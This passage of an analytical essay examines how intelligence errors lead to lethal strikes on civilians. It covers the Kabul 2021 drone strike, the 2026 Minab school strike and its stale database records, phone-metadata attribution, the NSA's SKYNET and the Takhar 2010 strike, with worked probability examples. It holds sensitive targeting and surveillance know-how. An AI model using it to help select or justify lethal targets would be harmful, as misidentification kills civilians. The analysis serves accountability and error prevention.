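- Arwin, 7, Benyamin, 6, Malika, 3, Somaya, 3, and Hayat, 2

Just Security reports that the team saw a man in the courtyard and took him for a combatant because of his association with Ahmadi. The man was Ahmadi's cousin and had once worked as a contractor for the US military. The team also took the large fireball after the strike as a sign of explosives in the car. Later analysis found that a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause of the fireball.

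McKenzie acknowledged the mistake on 17 September, a week after a *New York Times* investigation found no evidence of explosives. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then led a second review and interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had taken part in the strike. The published summary of his review, *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), concluded that the car and its occupant had posed no risk to US forces. It found no violation of law and blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new information as support for what one already believes. It recommended procedures to reduce this bias, better sharing of information during operations, and a review of how forces check for civilians before a strike.

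Said also told reporters that US forces had never tracked the Corolla they should have been looking for, according to The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021). According to an official quoted by TribLive, Said thought better communication might have raised more doubts but might not have prevented the strike. That is plausible because colleagues who have all heard the same tip can share their interpretations without correcting them.

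Said called the strike unique because of the pressure at the airport. Airwars (2023) found similar reasoning in other declassified US records, including a strike in May 2017 that killed two children after observers treated a vehicle's speed as grounds for attack. The error has therefore occurred without the pressure of the Kabul evacuation, but these cases do not show how common it is, because Airwars chose them as examples.

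### What an approver can ask

The commander can answer some questions about the garage with only a good summary. If the brief lists the inputs to the 0.87 score, the commander can see that the score is not a separate source. The commander can also ask how often covered trucks park outside ordinary garages at night, which takes local knowledge but no access to secret files, and consider whether the strongest single line of evidence would justify an attack if the others turned out to be copies.

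A summary that says only "several sources agree" cannot answer these questions:

- Do any two reports come from the same recording, image or informant?
- Had the imagery analyst heard about the call before judging the trucks?
- Did the developers train the models on the same labels?
- Did anyone look for signs that the garage was just a garage, and what did they find?

Source identifiers in the brief could show whether the reports come from the same informant, unless two agencies conceal that informant under different names. Finding out whether the image analyst had already heard about the pipes usually requires a call to the analyst. If so, the commander can ask someone who has not heard about them to look at the images.

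## Checking whether the record is still true: the Minab school strike

Sources can be independent and easy to trace but out of date. The entry listing the garage as an army depot may have been accurate when someone wrote it eleven years ago. If 3% of such sites change use each year, about 72% of entries (0.97¹¹) would still be correct after eleven years, and the list would not show which ones were wrong.

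On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The apparent target was the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The official US record still classed the school as a naval facility, although an American analyst had noticed about seven years earlier that its use had changed. Most of the public account comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has not published its inquiry.

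### How the building changed

The school building was once part of the neighbouring base, which Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) identifies as the compound of a missile brigade in the Guard's navy. A satellite image from 2013 shows the building and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to a July 2026 CNN report cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Bloomberg dated the completion of the walls and entrances to 2017, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's investigation. The two dates are compatible if the fence came first.

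The school still lay within the same walled compound as the base, according to the news agency AP's analysis of satellite images and maps. An analyst who had once outlined the whole site might therefore have seen no reason to redraw the boundary. AP also found that the school was one of more than 30 with the same name, set up for children of families tied to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils had parents who worked on the base, and others were local children from Minab.

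Erfan, citing Bloomberg's reporting, describes a commercial satellite image from 2018 that shows signs of a school: brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents that the school also had a website and had been online for years.

In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The site kept changing. NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more targets than earlier reported* says that a clinic there gained its own wall between 2022 and 2023. An image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, shows dozens of children playing in the schoolyard.

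### The morning of 28 February

The strike happened on a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. AP reconstructed the morning from interviews, video and satellite images. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and when the news reached Minab, the school's staff decided to send the children home and called their parents. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered two younger relatives a lift, but they were waiting for their own father. He heard the explosions about ten minutes after he left.

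Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were in the school at the time. AP counted at least five damaged buildings in the compound but could not establish how many missiles hit the school. Airwars (2026) concluded that at least two hit the school and a pharmacy beside it.

Estimates of the death toll range from 157 to 182. Airwars spent months matching names from public sources and identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, most of them school staff. It puts the total between 157 and 168, with 95 to 111 people injured. The figure of 182 comes from Iranian state media, which reported 168 dead children and 14 dead adults, according to Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*. AP gives the state media figure as 168 in all, so a total may have been mistaken for a count of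 children. Amnesty International had no access to the site and could not corroborate any figure.

The evidence that the missiles were American is strong. A military analyst told Reuters that a missile in footage of the attack was a type of Tomahawk, which neither Iran nor Israel has. A map the Pentagon showed on 4 March also marked an American strike where Minab is. On 11 March, OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported that a preliminary US assessment had found the United States at fault and that a formal investigation had begun. By June, the US government had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. President Trump told reporters, "I don't think it was us."

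### A correct note in the wrong system

The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported a preliminary finding that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Ali and Stewart (2026), in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, reported much the same for Reuters that day, citing two sources. The two outlets may have spoken to the same officials, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, but later reporting has supported the finding.

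The official data came from the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report. Its intended successor, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), should automate much of this work, but the move to it is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

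The tool in which the analyst recorded the changes in 2019 had no link to MIDB. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it either. Somebody would therefore have had to copy the finding into MIDB by hand, and an analyst without a "responsible producer" account could only have filed a change request. It is not publicly known whether this analyst filed one, or whether anybody with the right account ever read the note. A US official told AP that too few people across the staffs and agencies knew of the finding, and that the people developing targets did not know the building was a school.

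The table sets out what there was to know before the strike, and whether an approver at Central Command could have found it.

| What there was to know | Where it was | Could an approver have seen it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fence and a separate entrance, by 2016 or 2017 | Satellite images | Yes, by having someone compare an old image with a newer one |
| Painted walls, a pitch and playground markings, by 2018 | Commercial satellite images | Yes, in the same way |
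| An analyst's finding that the site had changed, 2019 | A tool with no link to MIDB | Not from the target record, only by searching the tool or asking the analyst |
| The school's name and activities | Its website | Yes, with an internet search for schools near the target |
| Children playing in the yard, December 2025 | A satellite image | Yes, if someone had obtained the image and examined it |
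| The record needed updating before use | MIDB and MARS, reportedly | Yes, and senior commanders reportedly bypassed the warning |

Only the analyst's note was hard to reach. An approver could have obtained everything else without joining a secret compartment, learning a dialect or understanding a model, but only by asking about this particular site. Within eight days of the strike, Human Rights Watch (2026) had reviewed about 40 public satellite images of the area covering 25 years, but its researchers already knew which site to examine. Central Command's staff had thousands of records and no list of which ones were wrong.

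The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of protected places such as schools, hospitals and mosques, which might have caught the mistake. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office from 2024, told AP that staff there knew the list was out of date. The office stopped updating it when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff. A building's absence from a current list would be some evidence that it is not a school, but absence from a list that is no longer maintained is very weak evidence.

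### Reviews that left the record unchanged

People reviewed the building several times after 2019, according to The Decoder, but nobody updated the database. The reviewers could have been careful and still missed the change, depending on what they compared.

Suppose a reviewer compares the garage's depot entry with the picture in the folder, and the picture is as old as the entry. Such a review might pass 95% of the sites that are still depots and 80% of those that are not. A pass would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2, and would raise the probability that the garage is still a depot from 72% to 75%. With a new picture, the reviewer might still pass 95% of the current depots but only 10% of the changed sites, which would raise the ratio to 9.5 and the probability to 96%.

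Repeating the weaker review adds almost nothing, because the next reviewer sees the same picture and will probably make the same mistake. It can even do harm if the file displays only the date of the latest review, because an approver may then think a record is current when three people have approved it from the same old picture.

The age of the imagery does not fully explain what happened at Minab. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the images used were seven years old. If that is right, they dated from about 2019, when the fence, the separate entrance and the playground markings were already there, so they were recent enough to show a school. A reviewer who checked only whether the building was still standing could have used them to confirm that it was.

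*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes another check, in which reviewers look over the targets again 24 to 48 hours before a planned strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images and pick out changes. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this at Minab. A reviewer with only the old record had little reason to be suspicious and request the comparison.

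Commanders could also have asked for vetting, and the national agencies that do it would have been more likely than Central Command to find the 2019 note. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting.

### The warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed

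On 7 July 2026 CNN reported, citing three anonymous sources, that commanders had approved targets despite warnings that the intelligence was years out of date. According to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a detailed summary of that report, the warnings were part of the database that staff used to develop targets, and both MIDB and MARS indicated that the information needed updating before use. Adding a target to the strike list required a senior officer's approval. In a CNN follow-up nine days later, Cohen wrote that two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason for proceeding despite the warnings and said that decision contributed directly to the strike on the school. Central Command declined to comment.

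Pentagon leaders put heavy pressure on lower-ranking officers to supply targets shortly before the war and for weeks after it began, according to the sources cited in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of the CNN report by China's state news agency. Analysts could not update every record in time, so they started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that threatened US forces most directly. They left fixed sites for later, and the record for the Minab base, more than ten years old, still had not been updated when the war began.

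That order of work made sense because a launcher's recorded position can be wrong within hours, while a building stays where it is, though its use can change. The intelligence agencies' older priorities made matters worse. Trump had made Iran's navy a main target of the war, but the DIA had traditionally put more effort into Iran's missiles and into China and North Korea, The New York Times reported. The commanders therefore wanted to attack a class of sites whose records had received little attention for years.

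In the commanders' defence, a warning that a record is old does not mean the record is wrong. If hundreds of targets carried the same warning, the commanders could not have used it to single out the school, and checking every record would have taken analysts away from work on the launchers. Waiting was also risky, because a navy that survives the first day can move its boats and missiles out of its bases.

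Still, the commanders could have struck the updated targets first and left the others off the list until someone had compared each with a recent image. That would have taken less work than updating every record before the war. A fixed base posed less immediate danger, which was the reason for updating the Minab record late and also a reason an attack on it could wait. Looking at one recent image of a single site next to a town was surely feasible under the legal duty to verify targets. It is harder to say whether this was feasible for every target on the list, but the commanders decided how many targets to include.

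### How far AI was to blame

People immediately suspected AI because US forces were using Palantir's Maven to process targets on a new scale. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, rejected this explanation in March. They said the Minab base had probably come from a target list people had compiled over decades, and that the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. They thought people had failed to notice gradual changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or not entered it in the database. The New York Times reported that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing software were at fault, but that officials thought this unlikely.

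Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since it can take in far more information than human reviewers. That is plausible for a system with access to recent images and the open internet, but a system that took the building's description from MIDB and displayed it on a map would repeat the error.

In September, Bloomberg published a less favourable account, citing officials involved in the unreleased inquiry. According to Erfan, the officials listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old intelligence and staffing cuts. Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it did not. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI, is stronger than the findings Erfan describes.

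Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. Its point about the data is fair, since the records belong to the DIA. Its point about deficiencies is harder to assess, because some of the staff reportedly thought the software identified them. If a program never checks the age of a record, it shows no warning whether the record is fresh or stale. The lack of a warning is then no evidence either way (a likelihood ratio of 1), but it will reassure a busy officer who believes the program does check. Palantir has since added a function to Maven for re-examining the intelligence behind a target.

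Much of this dispute is about two separate questions: where the false description came from, and why nobody caught the error in February 2026. The evidence on the first favours Albergotti's sources, who say people entered the description and left it in place. US target data in Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old in the mid-2010s, so stale records were a problem before Maven. Bloomberg's answer to the second question is credible but second-hand. Overreliance mattered only if staff skipped a check because they trusted Maven and would have done that check without it. They might have done it, if only because a slower process would have produced a shorter list. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports former officials' view that the software largely did what its makers had programmed it to do, while the people using it may have been unable to keep up.

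The reports by CNN and Bloomberg are also hard to reconcile. If MIDB and MARS already showed that the record needed updating, it is odd that staff were relying on Maven to flag this. Perhaps the warnings did not carry over into Maven, so officers working there did not see them. Or perhaps staff expected Maven to find the specific contradiction between the record and the site, not just warn that the record was old. If the warnings were lost between systems, displaying them in Maven would help. But if senior officers saw them and went ahead anyway, another warning would probably not have stopped them.

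### An inquiry that remains unpublished

The inquiry could answer this, but the Pentagon has not released it. A general from outside Central Command submitted an initial report in April 2026, according to members of Congress, and Central Command has held it since. A US official told Cohen that the delay was needed to look further into failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Cohen's sources said that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the interviews had revealed, although commanders were still launching strikes and could have used the information to avoid similar errors. By early July, the military had not ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment.

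In July, some two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account of what went wrong, and Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, also said he expected a full report (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon intended to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November to release the report. By early December, there was still no sign that the Pentagon had published it.

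## Establishing whose phone it is: metadata and identity

One line in the garage brief, "Enemy supply officer visits", comes from the location records of a single handset. These records are recent, so they are unlikely to be out of date, as the depot entry may be. But nobody saw the officer. A phone network recorded the handset connecting to its masts, and analysts inferred the officer's visits from those connections.

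Suppose the army now proposes to attack the officer himself the next time the handset appears at the garage. The nomination depends on four inferences:

1. The phone was active at that time.
2. It was at the garage, within the error of the measurement.
3. The officer was carrying it.
4. The officer is a lawful target.

Suppose the analysts give these inferences probabilities of 99%, 60%, 80% and 95%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The chance that all four are true is:

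0.99 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.45

The nomination is more likely to be wrong than right, even though three of its four inferences look strong. Because the location fix is weak, the nomination would have only a 60% chance of being correct even if the analysts became certain of the other three inferences, so more research into the officer's rank would achieve little.

The third inference is that a particular person uses the device. The fourth is that this person is a lawful target. That is fairly simple to establish for an officer in a regular army, who normally is one unless he has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. It is much harder for a suspected member of an armed group without uniforms, and Human Rights Watch (2024) points out that the laws of war presume a person is a civilian.

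### What the network records

Metadata is information about a communication other than its content. For the call about the "long pipes", it would include the two phone numbers, the time and length of the call, and the masts that carried it. Intelligence agencies find metadata useful because it needs no translation and software can search millions of records at once.

A phone record can contain several identifiers. The SIM card has a subscriber number, the IMSI, and the handset has a serial number, the IMEI. There is also the number people dial, which the phone company can move to a new SIM. Intelligence agencies use the term "selector" for any identifier they search for. None of these numbers identifies the person holding the phone, and the person who signed the contract may not be the one using it.

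| What the officer does | Where the SIM goes | Where the handset goes | Whom analysts may follow by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves his SIM to a new handset and sells the old one | Stays with him | To the buyer | The buyer, if they track the handset |
| Buys a new SIM and gives the old one to a cousin | To the cousin | Stays with him | The cousin, if they track the SIM |
| Lends his phone to his brother for an evening | To the brother | To the brother | The brother, whichever they track |
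| Leaves his phone charging at the garage | Stays at the garage | Stays at the garage | Nobody, since the phone is on a shelf |

When someone sells a phone or replaces its SIM, a familiar SIM appears in an unfamiliar handset, or an unfamiliar SIM in a familiar handset. An analyst who compares both identifiers can notice the change and ask who has the SIM and who has the handset. Lending a phone changes neither identifier, so this comparison won't reveal it. If a family shares one phone, it is more useful to ask who has it now than whose it is.

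People change phone numbers and devices more often in war. Human Rights Watch notes that people in conflict zones may do so when their access to networks suddenly changes, and concludes that a phone is not a reliable proxy for a person.

### What "near the garage" can mean

A network can estimate a phone's distance from a mast by how long the signal takes. Networks using GSM, an older mobile standard, measure this distance in steps of about 550 metres. One antenna typically covers a third of a circle, so a phone between 1,650 and 2,200 metres away could be anywhere in an area of about 2.2 square kilometres.

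Measurements from several masts narrow down the handset's location. Suppose they place it within 100 metres of the garage. A circle of that radius covers about three hectares, and at 15 buildings per hectare it contains about 47 buildings, including the bakery next door. Four nights of records may not help, since the officer may have been visiting a cousin in the same street each time.

Human Rights Watch considers neither mast data nor a phone's own GPS accurate enough on its own to locate the phone for a precision attack. This seems too strict for GPS outdoors, where phones are often accurate to within several metres. The error grows indoors and between tall buildings, and an approver usually needs to know which building the phone is in.

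### Behavioural signatures

If analysts do not know who uses a phone, they can look at how the person uses it. A behavioural signature is a pattern of calls, travel and contacts that resembles the pattern of known fighters. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, developed a program called SKYNET for this purpose. Slides titled NSA's *SKYNET* list some of the behaviour it looked for:

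- low use, with incoming calls only
- frequent swapping of SIMs or handsets
- frequent powering down
- repeated visits to places of interest, or travel on particular days of the week
- shared travel companions and contacts

Many people who take no part in the fighting use their phones and travel in the same ways as fighters. Someone short of money waits for others to call, swaps SIMs for cheaper rates, and switches the phone off when there is no electricity to charge it. A commercial courier drives the same road every Tuesday. A journalist who covers an insurgency calls its spokesmen and travels to remote places to meet its leaders. A fighter's mother shares many of his contacts and travels with him to family weddings.

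Yossi Sariel, who headed the Israeli signals intelligence unit 8200, described similar signs in a 2021 book. According to Human Rights Watch, they included being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phone or address. People in Gaza who have fled their homes several times would match the last sign.

A signature can still be good evidence. If fighters are 20 times as likely as other people to swap SIMs frequently, frequent swapping has a likelihood ratio of 20. Whether that is enough to identify someone as a fighter depends on how many other people there are for each fighter.

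### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose software scans 1,000,000 phones, of which 1,000 belong to true targets. It finds half of the targets (50% recall) and wrongly flags one in every thousand other phones (a 0.1% false alarm rate).

correct flags = 1,000 × 0.50 = 500

wrong flags = 999,000 × 0.001 = 999

share of flags that are correct = 500 ÷ (500 + 999) ≈ 33%

Only one flag in three is right, although the software correctly leaves 99.9% of innocent people's phones unflagged. If there is a 90% chance that a correctly flagged target has the phone when the missile arrives, a real target would be holding the phone in about 30% of strikes on flagged phones (0.33 × 0.90).

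The result depends heavily on how many targets there are to find:

| True targets among 1,000,000 phones | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct | Share correct and phone in the target's hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 5% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 999 | 33% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 990 | 83% | 75% |

An approver who knows only the software's error rates cannot tell which row applies. A good estimate of the enemy's numbers would help, but an estimate made by counting the software's flags will include the false alarms.

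The 90% may also be too high. If the software flags phones for frequent SIM swapping, it selects the ones that are hardest to attribute to one person. An army that tested its attributions on ordinary phones would therefore overestimate how accurate they are on flagged ones.

The software can still be useful as a source of leads. In the middle row, the scan raises the probability that a phone belongs to a target from 0.1% to 33%. An independent report with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise it to 83%, but a second analysis of the same phone's records would not be independent.

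### SKYNET and the journalist

The NSA tested this approach on Pakistan's mobile phones. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a June presentation that former contractor Edward Snowden gave to journalists, describes a search for couriers working for al-Qaeda's leaders. Analysts had the phone identifiers, or selectors, of seven known couriers and looked for people who used their phones in similar ways. They searched about 55 million selectors without following calls from known suspects.

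The analysts measured 80 features of each phone's calls and travel. Their first detector averaged the features of the known couriers and scored other phones by how close they came to that average. It worked badly. When set to find half of the couriers, it wrongly flagged 20% of everyone else.

They then used a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each a series of simple tests on the features. They trained it on six of the seven couriers and a sample of ordinary phones, checked whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this, leaving out a different courier each time. To measure false alarms, they used 100,000 random phones and assumed that all of them belonged to innocent people. If they accepted missing half of the couriers, the false alarm rate was 0.18%. It fell to 0.008% when they added training examples from intelligence reports containing the word "courier".

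Even low rates like these produce many false alarms in a population of 55 million. Popular Science calculated that 0.18% would mean about 99,000. The slides don't give the total number of couriers in Pakistan, so the last column below assumes 1,000.

| Detector | False alarm rate | Wrong flags among 55 million | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of known couriers | 20% | 11 million | 0.005% |
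| Random forest | 0.18% | 99,000 | 0.5% |
| Random forest with added examples | 0.008% | 4,400 | 10% |

Seven couriers are also very few for a test. If the forest found four of the seven, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 90%. Among the added examples, the analysts kept only the phones with "interesting" travel patterns, so the forest may partly have learned what analysts already expected a courier to look like.

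The analysts had better evidence from the full search. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", or selected for surveillance by the NSA. A random 500 would have included 0.64 on average. The forest was clearly finding phones of a kind that interested the NSA, but this doesn't show how many of the 500 belonged to couriers. An earlier analyst may have selected some of the 21 because of the same travel patterns.

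One slide shows the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The analysts thought it probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, and the slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda who "works for Al Jazeera". The Intercept (2015) reported that Zaidan was Al Jazeera's longtime Islamabad bureau chief and had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other al-Qaeda leaders. He "absolutely" denied belonging to the group, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*.

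If the phone was Zaidan's, the attribution was right and the software measured his travel correctly. The mistake was to infer his role from that travel, because a reporter who interviews al-Qaeda's leaders has to travel much as their couriers do. The slide also gives a watch-list number for him, so the label "member" probably came from an existing file rather than the random forest.

It is unclear what the NSA used the program for. Benton Institute's *The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* summarises a 2016 commentary that linked the slides to US killings. It quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, who said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata".

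The slides do not support a figure of thousands. They are about finding phones to monitor and do not mention strikes. The analysts examined a ranked list of 500, so the 99,000 false alarms were not 99,000 people on a target list. Still, a phone that the NSA begins to monitor can later appear in a nomination, and the government has disclosed little. SPYSCAPE reports that after the government invoked state secrets, a judge dismissed a related lawsuit by Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American whose lawyer said the United States had tried to kill him. The NSA did not answer when SPYSCAPE asked whether it still used SKYNET.

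There is a similar dispute over Israel's Lavender system. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that the system had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspects. In an extract in Longreads (2024), one source describes spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure it was a man. Intelligence sources cited by Ynetnews said the army approved extensive use of Lavender after a random sample suggested that it was 90% accurate. The Israel Defense Forces, or IDF (2024), replied that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that a listing alone cannot justify an attack, and that an analyst must identify each target and an authorised officer must approve it.

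### The Takhar strike of 2 September 2010

An American F-16 dropped two bombs on a convoy of six vehicles crossing a remote part of Takhar province, in northern Afghanistan, and a helicopter gunship followed, according to KPBS's *FRONTLINE* (2011). The NATO-led coalition, ISAF, announced that it had hit Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's deputy shadow governor for Takhar. A shadow governor runs the Taliban's parallel administration in a province.

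Kate Clark concluded in *The Takhar attack* (2011), an investigation for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, that the strike had killed a different man, Zabet Amanullah. She interviewed survivors, witnesses, police and Afghan officials, as well as senior officers in the special forces unit responsible. She found that the unit had relied on monitoring phones, with almost no human sources.

Emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011) quotes her report on how the analysts reached Amanullah. Information from a detainee led them to Amin, the detainee's relative, and they mapped Amin's network from its phone calls. One of the numbers Amin called was in Kabul. The analysts came to believe that its SIM had passed to Amin and that he now used it under the name Zabet Amanullah.

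But Amanullah was a real person, and the phone was his. He had been a Taliban commander until he laid down his arms in 2001, and had later worked for human rights. He was helping his nephew, Abdul Wahid Khorasani, run for parliament, and the convoy was on its way to campaign rallies. The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'* reports ten deaths, all of people whom villagers, the Afghan government and Western researchers considered civilians, while KPBS reports eight.

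The analysts had found the right phone in the right convoy, with its usual owner, but they wrongly believed that the SIM had changed hands. Longer surveillance of the phone could not have corrected this mistake, because it would only have confirmed that the man and the phone were together. When Clark's interviewees in the unit heard that a real Zabet Amanullah had died, they said they were not tracking a name but "targeting the telephones".

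The US military did not accept that it had made a mistake. In ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010), a team that included Afghan officials was "very confident" that the strike had killed its target, though it could not rule out civilian deaths. The team saw no campaign material on the outside of the vehicle in the aircraft's video and noted that passengers were carrying weapons. General David Petraeus, who commanded US and allied forces in Afghanistan, told the makers of a television documentary that there was "no question about who this individual was". *Kill/Capture* (Grey and Edge, 2011) also reports officials' explanation that Amanullah led a double life and that his real name was Muhammad Amin.

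The military's evidence remains secret, but officials described some of it. A spokesman quoted in *Murky Identities and Ties Hinder NATO's Hunt for Afghan Insurgents, Report Says* (2011) cited nearly six months of tracking, confirmation from a family member, and intelligence that Amin had been a shadow governor. Clark agreed that Amin held that post, so that intelligence does not help establish whether Amanullah was Amin. The relative's confirmation could be strong evidence, but the spokesman did not say what the relative had confirmed.

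A US official also told Grey and Edge that insurgents had talked about the target's death after the strike. The insurgents may have been repeating the coalition's announcement, since Amin said he had learned from the media that the attack was meant for him.

Amin could say this because he was alive, and Michael Semple, a former UN official and an expert on the Taliban, found and interviewed him in Pakistan. According to the Analysts Network's reply to ISAF, quoted in *Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011), the network then compared Amin's account of his life with details from the special forces and two independent sources. Amanullah's passport stamps also put him in India for medical treatment when, according to intelligence, the commander was running operations in northern Afghanistan, so it is hard to see how the two could have been the same man.

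It is less clear how the confusion began. Clark told Grey and Edge that she did not know whether the analysts had mixed up names or phone numbers. According to the newspaper account of her report, a Taliban leader in Takhar who knew Amanullah had used his name as an alias. If so, an analyst who heard an insurgent introduce himself as Zabet Amanullah could have understood every word and still misidentified the speaker.

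Simple checks might have exposed the error. Amanullah was living openly in Kabul, where he studied English and had a stake in a pharmacy. Clark argued that watching election coverage on television or talking to local people would have been enough to find him. Amin said that the two men had spoken by phone two days before the strike. If analysts had a record of that call, they had good reason to doubt that one man was using both phones.

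### Checks that do not depend on the phone

An approver can ask for evidence about the person that does not come from the phone's metadata. Voice recordings, camera footage and accounts from people who know the suspect can each test some of the four inferences.

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing voices | Who spoke on the phone during a call | A phone that changed hands afterwards, or a reference recording filed under the wrong name |
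| Seeing the person | Who is at the place, and perhaps who is holding the phone | What the person does, or a face too small to recognise |
| Asking people who know the person | Identity, family, work and reputation | Lies, feuds and rumours |

A voice comparison needs a recording known to be of the suspect. In Takhar, analysts would have needed a call Amin made before he supposedly took over the Kabul SIM. If his voice on that call matched the voice on the SIM, it would have supported the handover, and a mismatch would have been a strong warning. If they had taken the reference recording from the Kabul SIM itself, the voices would have matched whether or not the speaker was Amin.

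To confirm someone's identity visually, the crew also needs something to compare with, such as a recent photograph. Without one, they can only confirm that someone is there. Seeing weapons in the Takhar convoy did not establish who was in it, since the men carrying them might have been insurgents or campaign workers afraid of insurgents. Grey and Edge report that the campaigners had a police escort for part of the journey because they feared a Taliban attack.

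People who know the suspect can best say whether a name is an alias or a neighbour, but they can also mislead. The Independent quotes a former commander of a CIA-backed Afghan force, who said his men might have killed civilians because of faulty tips. Families can also be wrong or dishonest when they say a relative is innocent. Nadir Nadiry, of Afghanistan's human rights commission, said he had sometimes challenged NATO over a death or detention on a family's word, then saw information that showed he had been naive.

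For the officer at the garage, a voice match would help only with the third inference. Even a perfect match would raise the probability from 45% to about 56%, because the handset might still be in the bakery. A clear view of his face at the garage door would establish his location without relying on the phone. The only remaining question would be whether he is a lawful target.

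## Estimating who was not detected

The garage brief also contains the line "No civilians present at night". It comes from two drone passes after midnight, when the crew saw nobody on foot. The crew reported only what they could see outdoors, but someone turned that into a statement about the whole site. If a mechanic were asleep in the back room, the brief would be wrong even though the crew's report was accurate.

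A reviewer can reject a false alarm, such as a shed mistaken for a truck, by opening the image and checking what the software boxed. When the software misses a person, such as a mechanic, it produces no box, alert or record for the reviewer to check. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested software that searches drone images for missing people. They call such failures silent because an empty frame looks the same whether nobody is there or the software cannot detect the people who are.

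### Five ways to miss someone

| Why nobody noticed the person | How it could happen at the garage | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor was looking | A family lives in a caravan just outside the camera's view | A map of the ground the camera covered |
| Something blocked the view | A mechanic sleeps under the roof | Asking someone who knows the street |
| The detector failed | A man in dark clothes sits in the yard, and the software does not mark him | A person going through the video again |
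| The person was classed as something else | The software labels a boy with a bucket as a fighter with equipment | An analyst who judges the image without seeing the label |
| The person arrived after the last look | A driver parks for the night an hour after the second pass | Another look just before the strike |

A better detector would help only with the man in the yard and perhaps the boy.

### The Pentagon's casualty files

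All five causes appear in Khan's (2021) New York Times analysis of US air strikes. The newspaper obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 confidential military assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of these reports credible, meaning it considered the strike more likely than not to have caused civilian casualties. Reporters visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen others. In 35 of the credible cases, they found the exact place of impact, survivors and witnesses.

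| Cause | Share of cases in the military's files | Share of cases at the sites visited | Share of deaths and injuries at the sites visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to detect civilians | A fifth | 37% | Nearly three-quarters |
| Civilians mistaken for fighters | 4% | 17% | Nearly a third |

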